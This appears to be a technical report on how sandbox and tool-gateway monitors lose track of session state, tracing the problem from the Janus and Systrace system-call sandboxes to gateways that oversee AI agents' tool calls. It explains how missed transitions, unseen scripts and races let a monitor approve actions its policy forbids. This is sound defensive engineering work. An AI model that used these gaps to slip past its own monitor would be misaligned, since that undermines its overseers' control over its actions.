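# How monitors lose track of session state, from system-call interposition to AI agent tool gateways

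## Why a monitor keeps its own copy of session state

In computer security, a monitor stands between a program and a service the program uses, and allows or refuses each request. Engineers call this arrangement interposition. The service can be an operating system, a database or a website, and the program can be anything from a document viewer to an AI agent. Many monitors examine requests, or calls, one at a time. But what a call does often depends on what came before it, such as which directory the program moved into, which file it opened or which account it logged in to. Session state is everything set by earlier calls or events that changes what a later call does.

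The kernel, shell, database server, browser or website that executes a call holds the actual session state, called the authoritative state. A monitor outside it often works from its own copy or estimate, called the shadow state. When the two differ, the monitor can approve a call that its own rules forbid. Builders of Unix sandboxes had this problem more than twenty years ago, and it matters again now that AI agents keep shell sessions, database connections and browser logins open between steps.

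### From the reference monitor to interposition

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, is the classic statement of what a monitor should be. The Air Force wanted users with different clearances to run classified and unclassified work on one machine, and it had to assume that one of them was malicious and could write programs. Anderson starts from subjects (users and programs that access things) and objects (files, programs, devices, and also other subjects). A matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object lists what each subject may do to each object, such as read, write or execute. A reference monitor checks every access against such a list of permissions.

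Anderson required the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Operating systems of the time met these requirements poorly. GCOS III, for example, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, far too many for anyone to check.

None of the requirements directly addresses where the mechanism gets its information. This was hardly an issue for Anderson, who wanted the checks inside the operating system, in a "security kernel" that its designers had planned from the beginning. In such a kernel, the code that checks access to a file sits next to the code that determines which file it is. Anderson saw little chance of securing a system by retrofitting it.

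Interposition adds a check at the entrance to an existing system and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. On Unix the natural entrance is the system call, a program's request to the operating system kernel, for example to open a file. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) describe this boundary as attractive because it already exists, it guards files, the network and other processes, and nobody has to rewrite the application. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) draws on his work building Janus, a sandbox that runs an untrusted program and limits what it can reach. He describes Janus as an extension of the operating system's reference monitor that runs outside the kernel. When the program makes a sensitive call, a small kernel module pauses it while a separate policy program examines the call and allows or denies it. The kernel then either carries out the call or returns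 an error.

The policy program gets the call and its arguments, and often that isn't enough. The MIT notes run through the cases:

- Whether opening file "x" is acceptable depends on the current directory.
- Whether using descriptor 5 is acceptable depends on what the process has open under that number. A descriptor is the small number by which a Unix process refers to an open file or socket, and a socket is one end of a network connection.
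- A path such as "a/b/c" depends on what "a" and "a/b" are at that moment, since either could be a link to somewhere else. Turning a path name into the one unique name of the file it reaches is called canonicalization.
- An argument that is a memory address depends on what the program has stored there.

The monitor also needs to track a process's credentials, the user and group identities under which it acts. The same call can be harmless at one moment and a violation a second later because the session state has changed.

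How much session state a monitor needs to keep depends on its policy. A rule against ever creating a network socket requires no memory. Unix also reduces the need a little, because it separates opening a file from using it. A monitor can check each open and then let reads and writes on open descriptors pass. It needs memory when its rules treat one open descriptor differently from another or depend on the program's current directory.

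### Agents and tool gateways

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a large language model with tools. It receives a goal, then repeatedly picks a tool and reads the result. Each request it makes to a tool is a tool call, such as running a shell command, querying a database or clicking a button. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications call tools offered by separate servers. A tool gateway receives the agent's tool calls and decides whether they reach the tool. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute much of the difficulty of controlling agents' access to the fact that agents choose their own route to a goal. A user who approves a goal has not necessarily approved each step the agent takes toward it.

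The resemblance to Unix sandboxes is deliberate. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calls its monitor an interposition layer and cites Anderson for the concept. Agents also have plenty of session state. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes how one tool call can modify files, leave processes running, or change an application's memory and what its windows show, and the next call starts from that state. As with system calls, the same tool call can therefore have different effects at different times. What a click on "Confirm" does depends on the page and the account behind it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives the example of an upload command that a monitor must allow at first and deny two steps later, because the agent has meanwhile copied a sensitive file over the file being uploaded.

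A gateway observes less of what a program does than Janus did. A sandbox at the system-call boundary receives every request to open a file, no matter who wrote the code that makes it. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls observes only the actions the agent declares. When an agent asks to run a script, the gateway receives one request, but the script may make thousands of system calls, any of which may alter the session.

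### Why not just ask?

A monitor can infer session state from the calls it has seen and keep its own copy, or it can query whoever holds the authoritative state before each decision. Garfinkel gives two reasons a builder might prefer inference. It requires no change to an operating system that doesn't readily offer the information, and it avoids an extra query on each check. He still advises builders to avoid replicating state in the monitor and to make decisions depend on as little state as possible. He concedes that some overlap is unavoidable, because a monitor must at least track which processes it is watching, and the kernel tracks processes too.

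A tool gateway may also need its own copy because it has no way to query the session's state. A tool that runs a command and returns its output may have no separate function for reporting the session's current directory or settings. The gateway can then only infer them from the text of past calls and results.

### Copies and records

People often use "state" for both a monitor's copies of facts held elsewhere, such as the current directory, and the records it owns, such as the number of calls it has let through. Only the copies can differ from their source, because the monitor's own records are the source.

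*Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, contains a clear example of a record. When its monitor admits a call that counts against a quota, the call uses up quota even if its outcome is never known. The number counts the monitor's own admissions, so there is no outside state for it to drift from.

A crash can still erase a monitor's record, or two monitors can each hold half of it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but the user gets two items. One shared record prevents this if checking the limit and reserving the purchase happen in a single indivisible step.

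The state a monitor needs can depend on a rule's exact wording. A monitor can enforce "at most one attempt to buy" from its own record of the calls it allowed, but "at most one purchase" depends on the shop's records. If the connection times out after an order goes in, a monitor that counts confirmed purchases has a count of zero while the shop may have recorded one, and a retry could buy a second item. *Agenra* counts every attempt against the quota, so the monitor can rely on its own record, but this sometimes uses up quota on purchases that never happened.

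The contents of past results need the same care. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), an agent that has to refund someone must first list the past week's transactions, and may then send money only if the recipient and amount match a sender and amount in the list. The monitor can record that a payment was in the list, but the payment may since have changed at the bank. For last week's transactions, the record is probably still accurate. Records are more likely to be out of date in *LedgerAgent* (2026), where the monitor checks refunds and changes to orders or reservations against a ledger of facts from earlier tool results. Orders and reservations do change, so the design requires the agent to read the data again after every successful write.

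A decent test of whether a monitor's record is a copy is which value would be correct if it differed from another component's. If the monitor and the kernel record different current directories, the kernel's is correct, so the monitor's is a copy. The monitor's count of the calls it has admitted is not a copy, because no other component can correct it.

### The problem in symbols

A bookkeeper starts the month with a bank statement showing 100. She writes a cheque for 30, which the bank pays, and enters 70 in her book. She doesn't see that a card company has also collected 50 by direct debit, which leaves 20 in the account. When a supplier wants a cheque for 60, she signs it because her book, though added up correctly, still shows 70. The account is 40 short.

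Solko-Breslin and colleagues' formal model of monitoring has a state *s*, a transition function Δ that takes the state and a proposed tool call and returns the next state, and a policy Π that marks each state as Allow or Block. Before the tool runs, the monitor computes the next state. If the policy blocks that state, the monitor refuses the call and keeps the old *s*. Otherwise the tool runs and the computed state becomes the new *s*. Because *s* stands for both the state the monitor computes and the state in which the tool runs, the model makes it hard to express a difference between them. This is a fair simplification for their purpose, which is to bound the risk from unreliable classifiers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise has its monitor decide on a "synchronized representation" of the agent system's execution, so its decisions depend on that representation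 matching the actual execution.

The notation for drift used here is this report's own. Let *s* be the authoritative state and *a(s)* the part of it that the policy needs. The monitor keeps a shadow state *m*, which it updates from the calls and results it sees. The policy *P* takes a call *c* and a value, and returns allow or refuse. The right decision on *c* is *P(c, a(s))*, but the monitor can only compute *P(c, m)*. For the bookkeeper, *s* is everything in the bank's files about the account, *a(s)* is the balance of 20, *m* is 70, and *P* allows a cheque if it is no larger than the balance it is given.

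The monitor's decisions are right if two conditions hold:

1. At the start, *m = a(s)*.
2. Every event that can change *a(s)* changes *m* in the same way. That is, if an event takes *s* to *s′* while the monitor's update takes *m* to *m′*, then *m = a(s)* implies *m′ = a(s′)*.

The proof is by induction. The two values agree at the start and each event preserves the agreement, so they agree at every decision and *P* returns the same result for both. Besides the calls that pass through the monitor, events must include things like timeouts, server restarts, and other users' clicks. When the monitor does not observe an event, *m′* = *m*, so the second condition holds only if the event does not change *a(s)*.

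The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a correct decision. If the bookkeeper has 70 in her book but the bank holds only 20, she still correctly approves a cheque for 10 and refuses one for 90. Drift is hard to notice partly because most decisions are still correct.

Although *a(s)* should be as small as possible, *m* must also contain whatever the monitor needs for its next update, which can be more than the policy itself uses. Suppose the policy depends only on whether the current directory is inside the project folder. If the monitor stores only "yes" and the program then moves up one level, the monitor cannot work out the new answer, because that depends on how deep inside the folder the program was.

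### Four ways to fail

A wrong starting value breaks the first condition. The bookkeeper copies her opening balance from last month's statement. A monitor gets its starting value wrong when it assumes that a session begins fresh and it doesn't. Programs often borrow database connections from a connection pool, a set of open connections lent to different clients in turn, and a connection can arrive with the previous client's settings still in place.

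A missed transition is a change to the authoritative state that the monitor does not see or does not recognize as a change. Garfinkel reports that Janus could lose track of a socket's type in this way, because its developers had overlooked a call that changes what a descriptor refers to. Monitors that track only dangerous calls are prone to this problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system present only at the points where it intends to enforce something cannot build up the session state that its later decisions require. This seems right. Changing directory is harmless in itself, so there is little reason to block it, but a monitor that ignores it will misinterpret the next relative path.

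When a monitor models a transition wrongly, it registers the event but updates *m*, its copy of the session state, to the wrong value. For example, it might record a change of directory although the command failed. Or it might use its own version of the kernel's rules for resolving path names, which can omit corner cases or fall out of date when the kernel changes. With agents, tool results can also contain too little information. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes instructions for diagnosing errors in an agent's tracked state, with a warning that a tool may return only "success" while changing other fields that the result doesn't show. The possible causes it lists include predicting the change wrongly, misreading the result, and receiving a result with too little information, in which case only a second read would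 have helped.

A party the monitor does not watch can also change the session state. It may be a second process, another agent, a colleague logged in to the same account, or the service itself when a login expires. This is a missed transition by the definition above, but studying the monitored program will not fix it. *BunshinRL*, a paper on copying agents' workspaces during training, offers some indirect evidence that this matters for agents. It notes that restarting a workspace and replaying the same calls may produce different outcomes because of timing, background activity or remote responses. A monitor that derives *m* from past calls faces the same uncertainty, because it is in effect predicting the result of replaying them.

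Another party can also change shared state between the check and the execution. Garfinkel describes how the monitor permits a call based on that state, the state changes, and the operating system then performs an operation that the monitor never approved in that form. Here *m* equals *a(s)* when the monitor decides but not when the call runs. This can happen even if the monitor watches both parties, because it may approve calls from two threads of one program (strands that run at the same time and share state) in one order and the operating system may execute them in another. The induction assumes that each call finishes before the next event. Partly for this reason, Janus did not support multi-threaded programs.

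### Keeping a range instead of a value

A monitor that cannot be sure of the state can replace the single value *m* with a set of possible values, *M*, and allow a call only if the policy permits it under every value in *M*. This makes the two conditions easier to meet. At the start, *M* has to contain the true value, *a(s)*, and after each event it has to contain every value that could have resulted. Because the true value is then always in *M*, the monitor never allows a call that the policy forbids, though it may refuse some that the policy permits.

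If the bookkeeper knows that the card company may collect up to 50 during the month, then after the cheque for 30 she knows the balance is between 20 and 70. She correctly refuses the cheque for 60, because a balance of 20 wouldn't cover it. She signs a cheque for 15, because even a balance of 20 would cover it. She also refuses a cheque for 45, which is needless if the card company collects nothing that month.

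Solko-Breslin and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry in their work on probabilities. If an estimate of risk is never lower than the true risk, then any call whose estimated risk is under the threshold also has a true risk under it, and the approximation causes only some unnecessary refusals. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an older, related principle, fail-safe defaults, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It bases access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so access is denied by default and the system has to identify the conditions that justify allowing it. The range rule takes the same approach to facts.

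Tracking a set of possible states works only if the set includes the actual one. If a monitor's author has overlooked a call that changes the state, the set won't widen when that call occurs. The rule therefore handles uncertainty the author knows about but does little about the rest, unless the monitor also treats every event it doesn't recognise as one that could have changed anything. That stricter version is safe for the events the monitor sees, but it is restrictive. After one script that it can't analyse, a gateway would have to treat the current directory as completely unknown and refuse every later command whose acceptability depends on it.

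The bookkeeper can narrow the set of possible balances to a single value again by phoning the bank and hearing that the balance is 20. But if another creditor can still take up to 5 before her next cheque clears, the balance by then could be anywhere from 15 to 20, so the largest cheque she can safely sign is 15.

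## Janus and the type of an open socket

For several years Janus could approve a network operation that its policy forbade, because its record of a socket's type could be wrong. Garfinkel lists this case first among the project's mistakes.

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes the first version of Janus, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. This version confined the programs that web browsers launched to display downloaded documents and films. These viewers were large and buggy, and a hostile document could exploit one to attack its user. Janus let the viewer run but filtered its system calls through policy modules, each responsible for certain calls. A module could keep local state and update it whenever it examined a call, so the design allowed for shadow state from the beginning.

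### How a call gets its answer

In Garfinkel's 2003 account, the kernel module is called mod_janus, and the policy program, which reads its rules from a file, is called janus.

At startup, Janus creates a child process, which closes every descriptor it inherited. Janus attaches to the child through the module, and the child then loads the untrusted application. The application starts with no open descriptors, so the monitor's initial, empty record of them is accurate.

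When the application makes a sensitive call, such as opening a file, a hook at the kernel's entry point passes control to mod_janus. The module puts the application to sleep and notifies janus, which fetches the details of the call from the module and answers allow or deny.

In a copy of the module's source code with a version line from August 2000, which kenprice (2015) posted on GitHub, janus can also answer a call by telling the module to kill the process. If the monitor attached to a process disappears while a call is waiting, the module denies the call. The module stops only the calls that janus has told it to stop. Any other call runs immediately, and janus is not notified.

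### Five calls

Garfinkel's example is a policy for a web server. Programs on the internet mostly exchange data through two protocols, TCP, which maintains a connection and delivers data in order, and UDP, which sends separate messages. A program binds a socket to a numbered port to receive traffic there, and web servers conventionally use port 80. The policy lets the server bind TCP sockets to port 80. The server may not bind UDP sockets, but it may create them and connect them to other machines, perhaps to reach a DNS server, which translates names into network addresses.

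The bind call contains a descriptor number and an address that includes the port. It doesn't contain the protocol, because the program chose that when it created the socket. Janus therefore recorded each new socket's protocol and looked it up when the program asked to bind.

The table follows a program through five calls. The numbers 6 and 7 are the descriptors that the kernel happens to assign.

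| Step | Call | Kernel's descriptor table afterwards | Janus's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | socket: create a UDP socket | 6 is UDP | 6 is UDP |
| 2 | socket: create a TCP socket | 6 is UDP, 7 is TCP | 6 is UDP, 7 is TCP |
| 3 | close: close 7 | 6 is UDP, 7 is unused | 6 is UDP, 7 is TCP (a leftover entry) |
| **4** | **dup2: make 7 a duplicate of 6** | **6 is UDP, 7 is UDP** | **6 is UDP, 7 is TCP: wrong from here on** |
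| 5 | bind: attach 7 to port 80 | 7 is UDP and bound to port 80 | 7 is TCP, so Janus allows the call |

Garfinkel places the inconsistency at step 4. His account implies that Janus still listed descriptor 7 after the close, so its record was already out of date at step 3. This did no harm because the kernel rejects attempts to bind a closed descriptor. After step 4, however, descriptor 7 refers to an open socket of a different type from the one Janus recorded. Arch Linux's *dup(2)* manual page describes the old and new descriptors as interchangeable, so binding 7 binds the UDP socket that the program created in step 1.

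This is a missed transition. A builder could easily miss it because dup2 opens no file and contacts no machine. It only gives a second number to something the program already has. At step 5, Janus applied its rule correctly, but its information about the socket was wrong.

Janus would have blocked step 5, even after missing step 4, if it had deleted its entry for 7 at the close and refused to bind any descriptor without an entry. But dup2 itself closes the target descriptor if that descriptor is open, so a monitor can't rely on a separate close call to clear the old entry.

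### Why adding dup2 is a weak repair

The obvious fix is to intercept dup2 as well and copy the entry for 6 over the entry for 7. The trouble is that a process can come by a descriptor in many other ways:

- The calls dup and fcntl also duplicate descriptors. Garfinkel names both along with dup2, and ends his list with "etc."
- Linux later gained dup3, which he could not have named. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *dup(2)* (2020) has a change note from October 2008, more than five years after his paper, recording its addition to the page.
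- A new process inherits its parent's open descriptors. Garfinkel doesn't list this as a means of duplication, though the Janus startup procedure allows for it. He names it explicitly in a follow-up, Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum's *Ostia* (2004).
- One process can send a descriptor to another through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same machine, with the calls sendmsg and recvmsg. Garfinkel names this too, but in a separate part of the paper, on indirect paths to resources.
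- Since 2020 or so, a Linux process with the right permissions can take a duplicate of another process's descriptor with a single call, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *pidfd_getfd(2)* (2020).

Each way of copying a descriptor needs its own handling. With dup, the kernel assigns the lowest unused number, so the monitor must read the result after the call as well as the arguments before it. With fcntl, the monitor must check which command the program gave, because only some of them duplicate a descriptor. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *dup(3)* defines dup as equivalent to one of those commands, so a monitor that handles dup but not fcntl misses another way to do the same thing. When a process creates a child, the monitor must copy the parent's whole record for the child. When a descriptor arrives from another process, the monitor must find out what it referred to in that process,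 where it probably had a different number.

All of this is possible, but the record is reliable only if the list of state-changing calls is complete, and testing the calls already on the list will not reveal a missing one.

Refusing unfamiliar calls helps with part of the problem. The 1996 Janus let a call run only if some module explicitly allowed it, so a call added later, such as dup3 in 2008, would stay blocked until somebody had considered it. This rule would not have helped with dup2, which shells routinely use to redirect output. Almost any policy should allow dup2, so a builder who considers it will allow it, and may still not notice that it changes what a descriptor refers to.

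### Asking the kernel

The Janus developers instead removed the record and queried the kernel when a program asked to bind a socket. They used mod_janus for this, though Garfinkel notes that Linux's /proc interface, which exposes process information as files, would also have worked. The information had been available from the start, but the developers had overlooked the interface to it.

In the posted source, Janus sends a descriptor number to the module, which looks it up in the sleeping process's descriptor table and returns the type stored with the socket. The answer is right however the program got the descriptor, whether by duplicating another one or by inheriting it from a parent process.

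The module returns only the socket's type, which distinguishes stream sockets from datagram sockets, while the policy distinguishes TCP from UDP. For ordinary internet sockets, stream means TCP and datagram means UDP, so the type is enough. A policy that had to separate two protocols of the same type would need a different query.

Garfinkel grants that inferring state avoids the overhead of a query. I doubt it saved time in this case, and later measurements by Garfinkel and colleagues suggest why. On a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 laptop, a trivial system call took 1.00 microsecond normally and 9.70 when Janus intercepted it. A monitor that tracks descriptors adds roughly those 8.7 microseconds to every call that might duplicate one, whereas a monitor that queries adds overhead only when the program binds a socket, which a server may do once, at startup. That version of Janus didn't intercept dup at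 all.

Programmers with significant Unix experience wrote the faulty version, and various other people looked over the code without finding the error. A rewrite exposed it several years later. Goldberg and colleagues had called scrutiny by independent security researchers the best test of their system, and they had kept the first version to about 2,100 lines, partly so that others could evaluate it. They had also tried to minimise security-critical state.

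Those are good habits, but they weren't enough here. One likely reason is that no line of the code was wrong. The line that logged a new socket and the line that looked it up were both correct. To find the error, a reviewer had to think of a call that the program should have handled but never mentioned. We can't tell from one case how often reviewers miss such omissions, but it is a reason not to trust a shadow state just because it has passed review.

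### Two lessons

Garfinkel classifies the case as "incorrectly mirroring OS state", alongside the related mistake of duplicating kernel code, such as the code that canonicalizes path names. The case led him to advise against replicating state and to favour decisions that need little of it.

A policy that needs little state helps even where the monitor cannot query that state, but it may block legitimate operations or permit unwanted ones. A stricter policy for the web server could forbid UDP sockets. Janus could enforce this from the socket call alone, where the program specifies the protocol, without knowing what descriptor 7 refers to. The server would then lose its direct DNS lookups over UDP. A looser policy could let any socket bind to port 80, which also requires no knowledge of descriptors but permits what Garfinkel's policy was written to prevent. Under the stricter policy, a separate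 program could do the lookups for the server, although Garfinkel warns elsewhere that helper programs can inadvertently give a sandboxed application access that its policy never granted.

So the advice to use little state is partly advice to accept a coarser policy. That is often worthwhile, but the person writing the policy should know that they are giving up precision.

### When a query is not available, or not enough

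An intrusion detection system that reads a trace of system calls generally only observes. By the time it reaches the entry for a bind, the process may have closed the socket and exited, so the detector can't rely on querying the socket's state and has to reconstruct the descriptor table from the trace. Garfinkel considers this harder in some ways than sandboxing, because a sandbox can at least refuse calls that would make later ones difficult to interpret.

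Other questions are about what a process did earlier, and the kernel mostly stores current state. Suppose a policy forbids a process from using the network once it has read the payroll file. If the process has since closed the file, its descriptor table contains no trace of the read, so the monitor has to keep its own record.

Sometimes the authority holds the state a monitor needs but has no convenient interface for reading it. The builder may then have to add one, and adding code to the kernel is risky. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that a bug in the kernel could expose the whole system, while a bug in the user-level part would generally only make the sandbox ineffective. The Janus kernel module had about 1,400 lines of C. This objection is weak for the socket's type, because Janus could have used /proc instead of new kernel code.

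Frequent queries also take time. Ostia, the sandbox that Garfinkel and colleagues built after Janus, often makes several system calls to reach a decision, whereas Janus mostly compared strings for file operations. Deciding on a single file opening took 9.26 microseconds in Ostia and 3.27 in Janus. Compiling a small program, chosen as a bad case, took 24.5% longer under Ostia and 8.1% longer under Janus. Neither added more than 0.5% to the time for serving web pages, decompressing a file or encoding audio. Ostia does more than query, so the gap overstates the time queries take, and for most programs that time hardly matters.

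Even if Janus correctly determines a socket's type, the result can become outdated. Two threads of a program can share one descriptor table, so after Janus approves one thread's bind on descriptor 7, the other thread can make 7 refer to a different socket before the bind runs.

Ostia avoids this by having the monitor perform the operation itself. Each sandboxed process has a companion process called an agent (an ordinary program, not an AI system). To bind a socket, the sandboxed program sends the descriptor to its agent, which then holds its own descriptor for the same socket. The agent uses that descriptor to check the socket's state and, if the policy permits, to bind the socket. The agent therefore binds the socket it examined, even if the program changes its own descriptor 7 in the meantime. This allowed Ostia to run multi-threaded programs, which Janus refused to run.

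On current Linux, a monitor might do something similar without the program's cooperation. CS50's *pidfd_getfd*, a copy of the manual page for the 2020 call that duplicates another process's descriptor, notes that a process can bind a socket equally well through the duplicate. A monitor could therefore duplicate the program's socket, check its type and bind it. This works because bind changes the socket, which both processes can hold. A monitor can't change the program's working directory this way, because that call affects the process that makes it.

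## Working directories, links and credentials in Janus and Systrace

The kernel stores a socket's type with the socket, so a monitor can get it with one query. File names are harder because the kernel works out what a relative name such as "../out/log" refers to only when the call runs, using several pieces of session state. A monitor that judges the call beforehand has to get the same result.

### Reading one relative path

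A path that begins with a slash starts from the process's root directory, and any other path starts from its working directory. The root is normally the top of the file system, but the chroot call can give a process a different one. The kernel follows the path one part at a time. Two dots move up one level, except at the process's root, where they have no effect. When the kernel reaches a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path, it follows that path.

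Suppose a policy lets a program write only under /work, and the program asks to open "../out/log" for writing. The table gives four situations, with every name written as seen from outside the sandbox.

| Working directory | Root directory | What "out" is | File reached | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /work/src | / | a directory | /work/out/log | allow |
| /work | / | a directory | /out/log | refuse |
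| /work | /work | a directory | /work/out/log | allow |
| /work/src | / | a link to /backup | /backup/log | refuse |

The call is the same in all four rows. The first two differ only in the working directory. The second and third processes are in the same directory, but the third can't climb above its root, so the two dots have no effect.

If "log" is itself a link, the answer also depends on which call the program makes. Opening a file normally follows a final link, but readlink only reports where the link points. Systrace, a sandbox for OpenBSD and other Unix systems that worked much like the later version of Janus, handled calls such as readlink by resolving every link in a name except the last one (Provos, 2003, *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*). If a monitor also did this for calls that follow the final link, it would check the link's name while the program wrote to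 the file the link points to.

A policy can easily skip all of this. Jain and Sekar's *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* includes a sample policy that should stop an untrusted utility from overwriting existing files outside /tmp. The policy reads the file name from the program's memory and, without resolving it, passes it to two helper functions that test whether the file is in /tmp and whether it exists. Unless the helpers resolve the name themselves, the second would look up a relative name from the monitor's working directory instead of the program's. If it found nothing there, the policy would let the program overwrite a file that does exist. Provos criticises their system for not dealing with ambiguous names.

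### Janus hands the work to the kernel

According to Provos, the first Janus did not let applications change their working directory or call chroot, because it could not keep track of the result. With both calls blocked, a program keeps the working and root directories it started with for the whole run.

Many ordinary programs need those calls, however. Provos prints part of a Systrace policy that lets a DNS server chroot to /var/named and change directory to "/" and "/namedb". The rest of the machine presumably reaches "/namedb" as /var/named/namedb, so the path in the rule refers to the right directory only after the server has changed its root.

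Janus also needed canonicalization because its policy named files by their full paths. Its developers first wrote that code in the user-level policy program, and Garfinkel reports that they got it wrong by overlooking some subtleties. He does not say which ones they missed, but he lists several: whether to expand the last link, whether the process has a different root from the monitor, and whether two processes of one application have different roots.

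The oddest item on his list is /proc/self, a Linux directory whose contents depend on which process accesses it. For example, /proc/self/cwd leads to the accessing process's own working directory. If a program asks to open a file under that path and the monitor resolves the path itself, the monitor ends up in its own working directory instead of the program's. The path is absolute and contains no dots, so it doesn't look like one that depends on the process resolving it.

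Garfinkel calls this kind of mistake incorrectly mirroring OS code, as opposed to OS state. A monitor can have the right working directory on record and still reach the wrong file because it resolves names differently from the kernel. The error is also common outside sandboxes. Garfinkel mentions that then-recent reports on the security mailing list BUGTRAQ included several serious bugs in network services that had got canonicalization wrong the first time.

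The repair was to move the work into the kernel module:

1. When the program makes a call with a file name in it, the module copies the name into kernel memory.
2. The module runs the kernel's own canonicalization function on the name, in the context of the monitored process. That process's root, working directory and /proc/self therefore apply.
3. The policy program receives the finished name and compares it with its rules.
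4. If the call may proceed, the kernel uses the copy in its own memory and does not fetch the name from the program again.

The monitor now keeps no shadow state for the directory or the root, and it has no path-reading code of its own that could be wrong. Garfinkel says the change also cut several hundred lines from the policy engine, a large reduction for a component that Garfinkel and colleagues later counted at 1,400 lines.

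Having the monitor query the kernel for the resolved name would not have worked as well. Solaris has a system call, resolvepath, that returns the canonical form of a name, but Garfinkel points out that it does not account for differences between processes. The kernel would resolve the name for the monitor's own process instead of the one being monitored. The monitor might also need several extra calls for each decision.

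### Systrace borrows the directory

Systrace resolved file names in its user-level program, the policy daemon, without keeping a record of directories. According to the NetBSD manual (2003), one request to the Systrace device sets the daemon's working directory to that of the process it is monitoring, and another restores its previous one. Between the two requests, the daemon can resolve a relative name from the same directory as the process. OpenBSD's kernel code also switched the root directory, although the manuals mention only the working directory.

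Systrace obtained a process's working directory from the kernel each time instead of inferring it from past calls, so it did not matter whether an earlier attempt to change directory had succeeded or whether the process had inherited its directory from a parent.

The daemon borrows the process's directories but remains a different process, so a name like /proc/self would still lead to the daemon's own information. Provos doesn't discuss that case.

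The request also turned out to be too narrow. NetBSD's 2003 version takes only a process number. The version in OpenBSD's 2015 manual page, *SYSTRACE(4)*, also takes a descriptor, with a special value for the ordinary working directory. The descriptor is needed for newer calls such as openat, in which a program supplies a relative path and a descriptor for the directory where the path starts. OpenBSD added support for these calls to Systrace in 2011. Before that, a daemon that borrowed the working directory for such a call would have received the process's actual working directory, even though the call didn't use it. Asking the kernel keeps a monitor's information current, but the monitor's author still has to work out what each call depends on.

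Systrace replaced the file name a program supplied with the resolved name, which it stored where the program could not alter it. The kernel then refused to follow any symbolic links in the resolved name. Provos describes this as the defense against links that change between check and use. OpenBSD did not add the ban on links to its own code until October 2003, two months after he presented the paper.

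These checks were slow. On Provos's 1.14 GHz Pentium III, opening a file took 5.52 microseconds without Systrace and 139.20 when the daemon had to decide on a path with one component. Each further directory in the path added about 30 microseconds. In a test that unpacked, compiled and deleted a program, Systrace raised the number of system calls from about 137,000 to 726,000. Provos attributes the rise to the library function that finds the current directory's name, which made many small system calls on OpenBSD. NetBSD used a single system call for this, and the increase there was much smaller. The test took only 31% longer overall because the kernel handled the most frequent calls without consulting the daemon.

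Janus slowed file opening less than Systrace did. Opening a file took 20.42 microseconds under Janus, about 5 times the unmonitored 3.92, while under Systrace it took 25 times as long as unmonitored. The comparison is rough because the machines and operating systems differed, but it fits the expectation that resolving a name inside the kernel takes less time than resolving it from outside.

### State with more than one owner

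On Linux, threads can share a working directory and a root directory, and Garfinkel describes how this can lead a monitor to allow access to a protected file. One thread asks to open "log" while the shared directory is /work, and the monitor approves. Before that call runs, a second thread changes the directory to /private, which the monitor also approves. The first call then opens /private/log, which the policy protects. Each approval was correct when the monitor gave it, because the policy allows opening /work/log and changing directory reads no file. A chroot by the second thread can have the same effect.

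Tracking a thread's own calls is therefore not enough to determine its directory, and neither is querying the directory when a call arrives. The monitor would also have to stop every other thread that shares the directory until the call finishes. Garfinkel suggests that a kernel module could let the monitor lock this state. He thinks this is feasible because the state belongs to one process, not the whole system, but he leaves open how it would affect speed.

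A process's working directory can move without the process making a system call, even if it has only one thread. The kernel tracks the directory itself rather than its name, so if another process moves that directory elsewhere in the tree, `..` leads to a new parent. A monitor that stored the directory's path as text would then have an outdated path, and one that resolved a relative path before the move would have approved the wrong file. Garfinkel notes that this race has had little study compared with the races that use symbolic links.

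A monitor can avoid some of these problems by passing on a call that no longer depends on state that can change. Garfinkel and colleagues say that Janus was immune to the moved-directory problem because the kernel acted on the absolute name that Janus had checked. By the same reasoning, a later change of directory by another thread should be harmless, because an absolute path doesn't use the working directory. Garfinkel and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and they list the shared working directory among the races for which they see no simple fix in sandboxes of this type. An absolute path still depends on the root directory, so another thread's chroot could change its meaning.

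Their next sandbox, Ostia, went further and took over the working directory. An agent outside the program opens files on its behalf. When the program changes directory, the agent only updates a field in its own data, which it uses to interpret later requests. No separate value in the kernel affects the program's files, so the agent's record is authoritative.

Threads complicate this because each thread has its own agent, and when one thread changes directory, the change has to reach every agent. The agents cannot share a working directory because they change directory themselves while checking a path. Instead, each agent checks between requests for a change made through another agent and updates its own record. This reintroduces copies that must match, but only between agents that the same developers wrote.

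### Whose identity a call carries

The kernel's permission checks depend on a process's credentials. A process can have several user identities at once: the real identity of the user who started it, the effective identity that the kernel uses for most checks, and a saved identity that the process can switch back to. It also has group identities.

A process's credentials can change in two ways. It can call setuid or a related call, usually to give up privileges it no longer needs, or it can run a setuid program, a file that the kernel executes with the identity of the file's owner, often root, the administrator account. The second is easy to overlook, as dup2 was with the sockets, because the process only makes a call to run a program, and neither the call's name nor its arguments identify a user.

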